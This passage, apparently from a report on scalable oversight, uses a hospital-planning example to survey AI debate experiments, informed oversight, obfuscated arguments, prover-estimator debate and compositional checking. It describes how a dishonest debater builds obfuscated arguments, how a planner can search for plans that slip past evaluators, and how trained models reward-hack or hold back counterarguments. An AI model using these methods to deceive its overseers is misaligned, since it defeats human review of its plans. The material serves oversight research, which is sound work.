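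The hospital's growing dependence on the software is harder to expose, because each round narrows the debate to a smaller part of the plan. If the opponent objects to step 7, the proposer truthfully answers that moving purchasing into the software saves time, and wins. The same happens with steps 3 and 11. The proposer says nothing false about any step, but implies that a plan made of harmless steps must be harmless.

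So the opponent has to debate that implication. It could object that rotas, purchasing and patient records all run on one product after steps 3, 7 and 11, and that the hospital has no other way to run them. This objection fits easily within 250 characters. The judge can check the first part by reading three quotations side by side. The second part means that no step in the plan keeps the old systems available. No single paragraph can confirm that, but the proposer could refute it by quoting one line. If the proposer knows the plan and would win by quoting such a line, but doesn't, the judge has good reason to think there is none.

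This requires the opponent to notice that the three steps belong together. A twelve-step plan has 220 possible groups of three, and if neither debater points out the right group, the judge won't hear about it.

### Experiments with human judges

Whether a debate helps depends on what the judge would have without it. A common baseline is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. A director who questions only the system that wrote the plan is in a similar position.

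The 2022 reading experiments, in which arguments did not help, had a harder baseline to beat because judges could look at the story themselves. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, selected quotations did make the 194 crowd workers more accurate than the story alone. Parrish and colleagues used the 16 best judges from a trial group of 32 and gave them up to five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds.

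Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the story from the judges altogether. Their 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and scored

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Judges do best under this rule by stating their honest probabilities and stopping when another round is unlikely to teach them much. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

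Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at using evidence and at arguing for wrong answers.

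A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with stronger model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Human judges gained nothing from being able to question the debaters.

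Judges of an unfamiliar story have no opinion beforehand, but a director may already like the plan. Two newer studies tested judges with prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known science and technology. They made sure that about half started with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

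| Study | Task | Baseline | Accuracy at baseline | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Story questions, story available | Story and quotations without arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Story questions, story hidden | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Story questions, story hidden | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Story questions, story hidden | Question and answers only | 60% | 88% |
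| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 claims | Judges' own earlier answers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology statements | Judges' own earlier answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Consultancy did not improve judges' answers in either of the last two studies. But in the study by Carro and colleagues, judges choosing between two statements did only slightly better than chance after debates. This may be partly because the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

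Carro and colleagues also found that judges' confidence could help get more accurate answers from the same debates. People who judged alone or before a group discussion were right 61.3% of the time, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. When the researchers combined judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further. A hospital with several reviewers would therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to call a meeting.

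Consultancy may still be too easy a baseline to beat, because few real advisers are wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues for stricter baselines. It also finds that judges are hard to help when they can see the output of an AI system they know is usually, but not always, right. The director is probably in this situation too, since most of the plan's steps are sound.

### What the judge can already see

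Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone, using language models as judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone, but giving the judge the article helped more. When everyone had the same information, debate made little or no difference for judges somewhat weaker than the debaters.

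This suggests that the hospital director should read step 5 instead of listening to a debate about it, and use debate mainly to find out which step to read. Step 2 is closer to the experiments with hidden stories, because a debater may know, without the director knowing, that the hospital leaves the clinic's queue out of its figures. The debaters in those experiments could prove their claims with verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues warn that without these, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. The plan doesn't mention the queue, so the opponent would have to quote another document that the director trusts, such as the hospital's reporting rules. If neither debater knows about the queue, the debate can't reveal it.

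Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as the writer of a plan does. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. In consultancy, the judge found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, the judge noticed wrong choices much more often, but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

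None of these studies used plans. Like the physics experiments, they used questions or claims with known answers so that the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. The judges in the later studies also read whole debates, whereas the 2018 proposal, as Khan and colleagues note, had the judge check only one small part. The results therefore support using opposing experts, but they don't show that checking one path can replace checking a tree of a thousand questions.

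### Debate in training

People can't judge every debate used to train an AI system, so weaker models would have to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that model judging worked less consistently than human judging. When given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

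These models had no training in debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in debate, using mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions, a copy of it criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. Without the critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers.

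*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which the judge sees a problem, one proposed answer and a critic's argument. Approving a plan is closer to this than to choosing between two rival answers.

The critic can also mislead the judge. In the early mathematics runs, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain. A critic trained without such a limit might also get sound plans rejected, so the hospital should first test the critic on plans known to have worked.

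## When evaluators know less than the planner

Like debates, separate judges and trees of subquestions can't reveal the clinic's uncounted queue if nobody involved knows about it. The planning system may know more than all its evaluators together. It may have chosen step 2 because of that queue, and a judge could read the step twenty times without learning this.

### Informed oversight

To judge an agent's action properly, an evaluator has to know everything the agent knows about how good the action is. Otherwise, an agent that learns from the evaluator's scores can do well by choosing actions whose faults only the agent can see. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem.

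Making the evaluator more capable does not necessarily help. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes an agent that has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that the rest can be completed. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over some of the squares. The evaluator may be better at Sudoku but find only solutions that don't match those squares, and so can't tell whether the agent did its job. In another example, the agent has to supply pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. An evaluator who can't detect the messages can't reward the agent for leaving them out.

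In both examples, the answer omits something the agent worked out while producing it. If the agent can't predict when the evaluator will overrate or underrate an action, its best way to get a high score is to choose a good action. Step 2 doesn't meet this condition if the planning system can predict that a director who doesn't know about the queue will overrate the step. One remedy is to show the evaluator the agent's thinking as well as its answer, but then the evaluator has to understand how the agent thinks.

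*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with cameras. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions that make the pictures look fine. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model's predictions take the tampering into account, so in a sense the model contains information about it, but the predicted pictures don't show it. The hospital's reported average is like one of these cameras, and step 2 moves patients out of what it measures.

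### Universality

Christiano later proposed a condition, called universality, under which evaluators would not have this problem. Roughly, the evaluators together must know everything useful that the planner knows. *Towards formalizing universality* makes this more precise by comparing a question-answering system, A, with another computation, C. A could be a team of judges with AI assistants, and C could be the program that wrote the plan.

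We can find out what A believes by asking it. C might not answer honestly, or at all, so we have to infer its beliefs from what it does. For example, if we assume a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its move which line of play it expects to succeed. There are several reasonable ways to make such inferences, and A has to be better informed than C under all of them.

"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because even true information sometimes moves an estimate in the wrong direction. Christiano's definition relies on trust instead. Let E₁ be A's expectations, E₂ the expectations inferred for C, and E those of an outside observer. A dominates C if

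E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂. In other words, an observer who knows A's estimate has no reason to change it after hearing C's. A is universal if it dominates every possible C. Christiano is mainly interested in cases where A needs only slightly more computing power than the C it is dealing with.

Suppose the evaluators expect patients at the clinic to wait two hours, and the director learns that the planning system predicts five. If the evaluators are universal, they have already considered whatever led the system to predict five, so the director should still expect two. If the prediction instead reflects a staff shortage that the evaluators missed, they are not universal, and the director should move towards five.

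X can also be something broad, such as how satisfied the director will be with the plan in five years. Universal evaluators would have to include the planner's knowledge of the queue in that estimate, even if nobody had asked about queues. An embedded goal that the planner knew about would therefore lower the evaluators' rating of the plan, and further questions could reveal why. If the planner tried to trick the evaluators, an observer would not expect it to succeed, but this does not guarantee that it would fail, because the definition depends on what the observer believes.

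This condition is hard to meet because much of a system's knowledge may come from patterns in data. For example, a program might search for the simple rule that best predicts the labels on a set of images, and find one that detects a curve typical of dogs. The rule's track record is a good reason to trust it even if nobody can explain it, so universal evaluators must be able to work out what it implies. Similarly, a system trained on the records of thousands of hospitals might correctly predict that the clinic will become overloaded, without a reason a person could follow.

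Christiano did not think that debate, amplification or the other proposals he discussed would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms. Showing each judge very little makes universality even harder to achieve, because people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of material at once.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The physics debates at OpenAI revealed a more specific obstacle. New rules helped against evasive and ambiguous debaters, but Barnes and Christiano found no rule that worked against obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. A dishonest debater can win with one under these conditions:

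- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument has too many steps for anyone to be likely to find a flaw by looking through it.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

Against a long, flawed argument, the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Any step the judge checks will be right if the argument is correct, and almost always right if it is flawed. To help the judge tell the two apart, the honest debater would have to convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the correct argument. The honest debater may not know whether that is true, or may know it only from experience that is hard to convey in a debate.

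Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater shows that a standard test identifies the number as composite, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Splitting the range again gives smaller claims with the same problem.

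In the last section's debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the error because he had unlimited computing power, but without it he can only guess.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and an honest debater could probably persuade a judge that checking the test's proof is much easier than factoring the number. The arguments they encountered in practice were harder to tell apart.

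### How to build an obfuscated argument

A dishonest debater can argue for a conclusion without knowing where the flaw in the argument is, or even whether the conclusion is false. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the conclusion is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the conclusion is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and should support the conclusion if the judge assumes the subclaim is true. The debater then argues for the subclaim, and for the step from it to the conclusion, by picking further subclaims in the same way.

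Suppose the proposer of the hospital plan wants to defend the false conclusion F, that no patient will wait longer. It makes two claims:

- A: the clinic has enough staff for the extra patients.
- A ⇒ F: if the clinic has enough staff, no patient will wait longer.

Because F is false, exactly one of the claims A and A ⇒ F is false. If A is true, A ⇒ F is false. If A is false, A ⇒ F counts as true by logical convention. An opponent who knows nothing about the clinic's staffing can't tell which claim to attack.

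The proposer then picks another uncertain claim, B, and defends A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It splits A ⇒ F in the same way, using a claim C. There are now four claims, and again exactly one is false. Each further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, still with only one false. A real argument would not be this neat, but the calculation shows how a debater can spread doubt thinly across many claims without knowing which one is false.

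Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments didn't look much better. They published two incomplete ones, each of which already had around 30 claims with less than half filled in. The largest disagreement over a claim at the bottom was whether its probability was about 100% or 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which was probably unrealistic.

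Amplification has an equivalent problem if someone splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. A tree of subquestions that reaches a wrong answer this way can look the same as a good one until someone examines all of it.

### How much random checking finds

If neither debater can point to the flaw, the judge can only check steps at random. Suppose an argument has n steps, f of them flawed, and the judge makes k checks, possibly choosing the same step more than once. The chance of finding at least one flaw is

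1 − (1 − f/n)ᵏ

With 20 checks of a 1,000-step argument, this gives:

| Flawed steps | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 88% |

The judge would have to check 500 different steps to have an even chance of finding a single flaw. But if the conclusion stays true unless at least 100 steps are wrong, 20 checks give fairly good protection. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

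Debate can establish much less in theory if the debaters are limited to polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano say the judge can then trust only conclusions in a class called MA, for Merlin–Arthur, rather than every conclusion in PSPACE. In that class, Merlin writes out a complete proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and with a small risk of error. MA contains NP, lies within Σ₂P, and is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

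If the debaters can write out the whole argument, debate loses much of its purpose, because a model trained to imitate a human checker can read all of it.

Human experts face the same difficulty. They are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. A physicist may distrust an argument because similar approaches have caused problems before. The distrust may be justified, but the judge can't use it to find which step is wrong.

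### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, is the prover and the other, Bob, is the estimator:

1. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He can make it depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
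3. Alice chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities conflict with the one he gave for the claim above and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. She loses points if she predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, the person decides whether Bob was wrong. Later rounds are worth more, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

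Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and Alice gains very little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares Bob to someone reviewing a program written as one giant function, who can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to say where.

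Now suppose Alice honestly defends a true claim that needs all ten subclaims to be true. A dishonest Bob can again give each one 90% and insist that the main claim is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten points off on any subclaim, so Alice can't win much either. Brown-Cohen and Irving deal with this by requiring stability, which means that if the probabilities of the subclaims change by less than ε, the probability of the main claim must change by less than ρε, where ρ is less than 1.

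For example, suppose a claim rests on three independent subclaims, and Bob lowers the probability of each from 100% to 90%. If the claim needs all three, its probability drops to 73%. If any two are enough, it drops only to about 97%. The main theorem sets ρ to one half, so a change of ten points in each subclaim may move the main claim by at most five. The argument that needs only two subclaims therefore passes, and the one that needs all three fails.

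Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can win against any Bob if she is honest, her argument is stable, and she can answer all of its subclaims correctly. They also prove that for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that wins on average over many questions without needing vastly more computing power than she does. The bound on Bob's computing power rises more than fourfold with each subclaim Alice adds to a round, so the proof works only if she uses a small, fixed number per round.

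The second result holds even if Alice's argument is unstable. Instability therefore makes the method less useful by blocking some correct arguments, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the protocol returns no answer to questions without stable arguments, and that it won't be very useful if these are a large share of the questions people care about.

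Alice can make an argument stable by supplying enough independent pieces of evidence for each claim and letting the majority decide. However, safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. For example, three reports that the clinic can cope with more patients are not independent if they all use the same patient forecast.

An older protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation without needing this form of stability, but its debaters have to write out the full argument. Alice goes through it step by step, Bob can stop her at any step he disputes, and the judge checks that step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives a version for judges whose answers vary, in which the judge settles the dispute by taking 192d² log 100 samples of the step. Here K measures how strongly the outcome depends on the probabilities of the steps,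 and d is about 150K. With K equal to 1, that is about 20 million samples, far more than people could provide, although constants in proofs are often far larger than practice requires.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post and that the paper's title was a bit misleading.

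Barnes always saw the problem as how to accept long, correct arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones that look just like them. Rejecting everything that might be obfuscated is easier. She also thought the stability condition was strong, because it excludes any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

Irving agreed with her assessment. According to the summary, the paper offers one route to stability but does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, Irving's colleague at the UK AI Security Institute, was less sure that Barnes was right to expect so little change. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not seen them as purely a problem of accepting correct arguments, and that these people should change their views significantly.

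Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might rarely arise in practice. Honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence, and her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim. Second, a future protocol might let a judge tell whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. Mathematicians, for instance, often have concepts that let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. A judge who could confirm that the debaters had such concepts could trust a long argument if they found no flaw in it.

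Experiments so far can't show how common the problem is. Irving thought that most later studies of debate had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted studies in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each question and get the right answer very reliably, rather than just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau suggested a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe another correct proof, so the judge would have to rely on arguments about which proof a textbook would naturally use. It isn't obvious what independent evidence would look like in that case.

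### A successor and a first test

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses at once, or picks one at random for the next round. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which one is false.

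In their example, a claim is true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least one sixth of all the papers. So if Bob picks a paper at random from those she says support the claim, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one she misrepresented. If Alice instead says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error is enough to reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

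Li and colleagues use a quantity from complexity theory, fractional block sensitivity, to measure this dependence. Call it ρ (it is not the ρ in the definition of stability). It is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers. For a claim that needs every one of its n subclaims, it is n. After d rounds, a false claim is caught with a probability of at least

1 / ρᵈ

and repeating the debate raises the chance. For instance, a tree with 99 subclaims per claim and three rounds has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 throughout, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 debates raise that to 95%. If each claim instead needs all of ten subclaims, three rounds give a chance of only 1 in 1,000, the same as checking one of the thousand bottom claims at random.

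The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee applies to each question separately instead of on average, which matters to a director who has only one plan to approve. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes training harder.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for judgments. This limit is a problem for the weakest-link rule, which has the highest possible sensitivity because one bad part reverses the verdict. It hardly matters for the hospital's plan, since judges can read all twelve steps. If a plan had thousands of steps, judges would have to read most of them unless someone had a better way of finding the bad one.

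*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training didn't work. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to 50%.

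Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from them, but they do not regard their results as a refutation. The models are tiny by current standards and often couldn't divide a claim sensibly. The experiment also included no obfuscated arguments, so it doesn't show whether the protocol can withstand them.

### Searching for plans that score well

A planner can also benefit from its evaluators' mistakes without building a deceptive argument. Suppose the evaluators wrongly approve one harmful plan in 1,000. They will almost certainly reject a single harmful plan, but a system that tries 5,000 different harmful plans and submits the highest-scoring one has a 99% chance of finding at least one that gets through.

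The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents that search for plans an evaluator will rate highly, because a powerful search will find the evaluator's errors. Turner preferred agents that care about the outcome itself and so have no reason to look for plans that fool anyone. A developer who took this advice would still have to check whether training had produced such an agent, and one way is to evaluate its plans.

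Turner's argument is most convincing if the evaluators stay the same while the planner improves, but amplification and debate are meant to improve the evaluators too. Christiano anticipated part of the problem in *Towards formalizing universality*. He accepted that someone who selects from many computations may find one that tricks the evaluators, and proposed applying universality to the whole process, including the selection. The evaluators would then have to know whatever the search had learned about which plans score well. This answers the objection in principle, but no existing method is known to meet that requirement.

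For the hospital, the search might try thousands of ways to lower the reported average and find that sending patients to the clinic works best. If the director asks only why the search chose this version of step 2, "because it lowers the average" is a true answer, but the 5,000 rejected versions could be more informative. If every version that kept the clinic's patients in the count scored much worse, the director would have a good reason to ask how the hospital calculates the average.

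### What the planner knows

In prover-estimator debate, both debaters have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if one debater, Alice, knows where the flaw is and the other, Bob, doesn't. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her thoughts or her context, but that this doesn't hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model. The protocol therefore deals with flaws that neither side can find, but still needs something like informed oversight for flaws that only the planner can find.

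A hospital that buys its planner from one company and its critic from another may lose this shared knowledge. If it uses two copies of the same model instead, the critic might know about the clinic's queue and not mention it. Buhl and colleagues list this among the problems their safety case would have to solve. During training, a debater might avoid certain good counterarguments to keep them hidden from people, so training could never reward it for using them. Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas for detecting this but do not yet know how to rule it out.

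None of this helps if the planner doesn't know about the effect. The planner may never have considered what it would take to leave the software supplier, but could work it out from the contract and the other steps if asked. A good question is then enough, and a debate gives the opponent a reason to ask it. But if nobody has the information needed to tell whether rival products will be able to read the hospital's records in five years, the debaters can only forecast. The director would learn more by having someone export a sample of the records and try to load it into another product before signing step 5.

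## Aims that no single step reveals

Evaluators who know everything the planner knows can still miss an embedded goal if they never consider the right steps together. Suppose three judges each read one of steps 3, 7 and 11 of the hospital plan, which move rotas, purchasing and patient records into the same software. Each judge asks whether the hospital could cope if it lost the software. The judge reading step 3 says yes, because purchasing and records run on other systems and staff could write rotas by hand for a few weeks. The other two judges reason the same way about their own steps. Each answer would be right if the hospital carried out only that step, but it is wrong for the whole plan because all three functions would then depend on the same software.

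Some properties carry over from the steps to the plan. If no step employs unlicensed staff, the plan employs none. But twelve affordable steps can add up to an unaffordable plan, and steps that each leave people able to manage without a product can together make them dependent on it. The weakest-link rule misses such problems because it assumes that every property carries over. The deletion test doesn't catch the dependence either, because all three steps save time.

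Judges could read combinations of steps instead of single steps, but the number of combinations grows quickly:

| Steps in the plan | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 | 495 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |

Judging the 220 groups of three at five minutes each would take about 18 hours. The 161,700 groups in a hundred-step plan would take nearly 13,500 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. If judges wrongly objected to 1% of harmless groups, the director would have about 1,600 false alarms to look into. A judge who reads three steps at a time could still miss an aim that needs four.

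### When separate checks are enough

Computer scientists who prove that programs are correct have a similar problem. A system of ten components with ten possible states each has ten billion combined states, too many to check one by one. Amla, Emerson and colleagues describe the usual solution, assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component guarantees certain properties based on assumptions about the others.

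Grumberg (2017) writes ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. For two components, the basic rule is

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components running together and "true" means that no assumption is necessary. Grumberg gives the rule for safety properties, which say that some bad event never happens.

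For example, let P be the property that a ward never has fewer than two nurses on a shift. M₁ is a program that puts three nurses on every shift, and M₂ is a program that approves leave. The assumption A is that M₂ never gives two nurses from the same ward the same shift off. One judge reads only M₁ and confirms that if A holds, at least two nurses remain on each shift. Another reads only M₂ and confirms that A holds. Leaving aside sickness, P then holds for the hospital, although neither judge has read both programs.

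The judges could split the work because someone had already chosen P and thought of a suitable A. Grumberg also discusses algorithms that can learn A automatically, but they need P first. Finding good assumptions can take most of the effort. *You assume, we guarantee* reports that attempts to use the method on large verification problems yielded no instant solutions, and that success depended critically on building suitable simplified models of the surrounding components.

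The hospital could use the same approach to protect its freedom to change supplier. Suppose it wants to be able to replace the software within 90 days. Moving the rotas to another product would take 40 days, purchasing 50 and patient records 60, and staff can move only one at a time. A judge who compares a single step with the 90-day limit will approve it, but the three together take 150 days. If the director instead divides the limit in advance, allowing 30 days per step, all three judges object, and they detect the distributed aim without reading each other's steps.

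Dividing the limit can also cause false rejections. Moves of 20, 25 and 40 days total 85 days, which is within the 90-day limit, but the judge checking the 40-day move would object. Formal rules can have a similar weakness. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed that several compositional rules cannot establish certain properties even when the whole system has them, and derived a rule that avoids this. The hospital's judges could avoid false rejections by reporting the number of days instead of a verdict, so that someone could add them up.

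Judges also have to be careful about relying on each other. Suppose the judge of step 3 decides that staff could rebuild the rotas from the purchasing data, and the judge of step 7 decides that staff could rebuild the purchasing data from the rotas. Both may be right, but if the software fails, the hospital loses both sets of data at once and can rebuild neither. Amla and colleagues warn that naive assume-guarantee reasoning can be circular in this way and therefore unsound. At least one judge has to find a backup that doesn't depend on the other's step.

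### Properties that do not combine

Some properties are much harder to check part by part, even when everyone knows what they are. One is noninterference, the computer security requirement that what outsiders can observe must not depend on secret information. Suppose the secret is a single yes or no. One program publishes the secret unchanged if a coin lands heads and reversed if it lands tails. Another program publishes how the coin landed. Either output alone reveals nothing about the secret, so two judges who each examine one would find no leak, but someone who sees both can work out the secret.

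Unlike a bad event such as a ward with one nurse, a leak does not appear in a record of what happened, because it depends on how the outputs would have differed if the secret had been different. Whether an output is safe can therefore depend on everything else that outsiders can see.

The hospital's freedom to change supplier is also about what could happen rather than what will. The 90-day limit made it possible to divide this freedom among the judges by turning it into a sum. Other losses have no such number. For example, each step might give the supplier a little more influence over how the hospital organises its wards, and nobody could give every judge a fixed share of acceptable influence.

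### Defects spread across a program

People who read software to find defects often face some that no single part reveals. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood call a defect delocalised if the information needed to recognise it is spread throughout the software. Object-oriented programs are especially prone to such defects because they consist of many small procedures that call one another. Even a few lines that check whether an email address is registered may rely on three procedures defined elsewhere.

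In their experiment, 47 computer science students inspected Java programs without following any particular method. The programs contained 20 defects, nine of them delocalised. On average, inspectors found about 51% of the delocalised defects and 76% of the others. Eight defects were found by half of the inspectors or fewer, and six of those were delocalised, including two that nobody found. However, one delocalised defect was found by every inspector, and another by 91% of them.

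The researchers then tried to help inspectors bring the scattered information together. In an experiment with 64 students, some inspectors started with the parts that depended least on others and wrote a short description of each procedure so they wouldn't have to reread the procedure later. They found slightly more defects on average than inspectors without a method, but the difference was not statistically significant. But at least one of these inspectors found each defect, whereas the other group had some defects that no one found.

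A third experiment compared this method with a checklist and with tracing examples of how people would use the program. Each method had 23 inspectors, and the code contained 14 defects, eight of them delocalised.

| Method | Defects found, of 14 | False alarms | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 |
| Describing each procedure | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Tracing examples of use | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 |

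The differences in defects found were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The checklist did best overall, but inspectors who described each procedure seemed to do best on the delocalised defects. There was one defect that no inspector found, and defects involving something missing were generally hard to find.

These results modestly support having judges write down exactly what each step of the hospital plan changes. The note "Rotas move into the scheduling software and the old rota system closes" would help a later judge connect step 3 with step 7, whereas "Rotas become faster" would not. But the inspectors were students, and nobody had designed the defects to look harmless to each reader. A proposer trying to hide an aim spread across several steps could make it harder to find than these defects were.

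### Reviewers with separate responsibilities

Another way to divide an inspection is to give each reviewer the whole document but a different kind of fault to look for. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, tested this with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, repeating an earlier experiment that had used 48 graduate students. Teams of three inspected two specifications, documents that describe what a program should do. The specification for a water-level monitor had 42 known faults in 24 pages, and the one for a car's cruise control had 26 faults in 31 pages.

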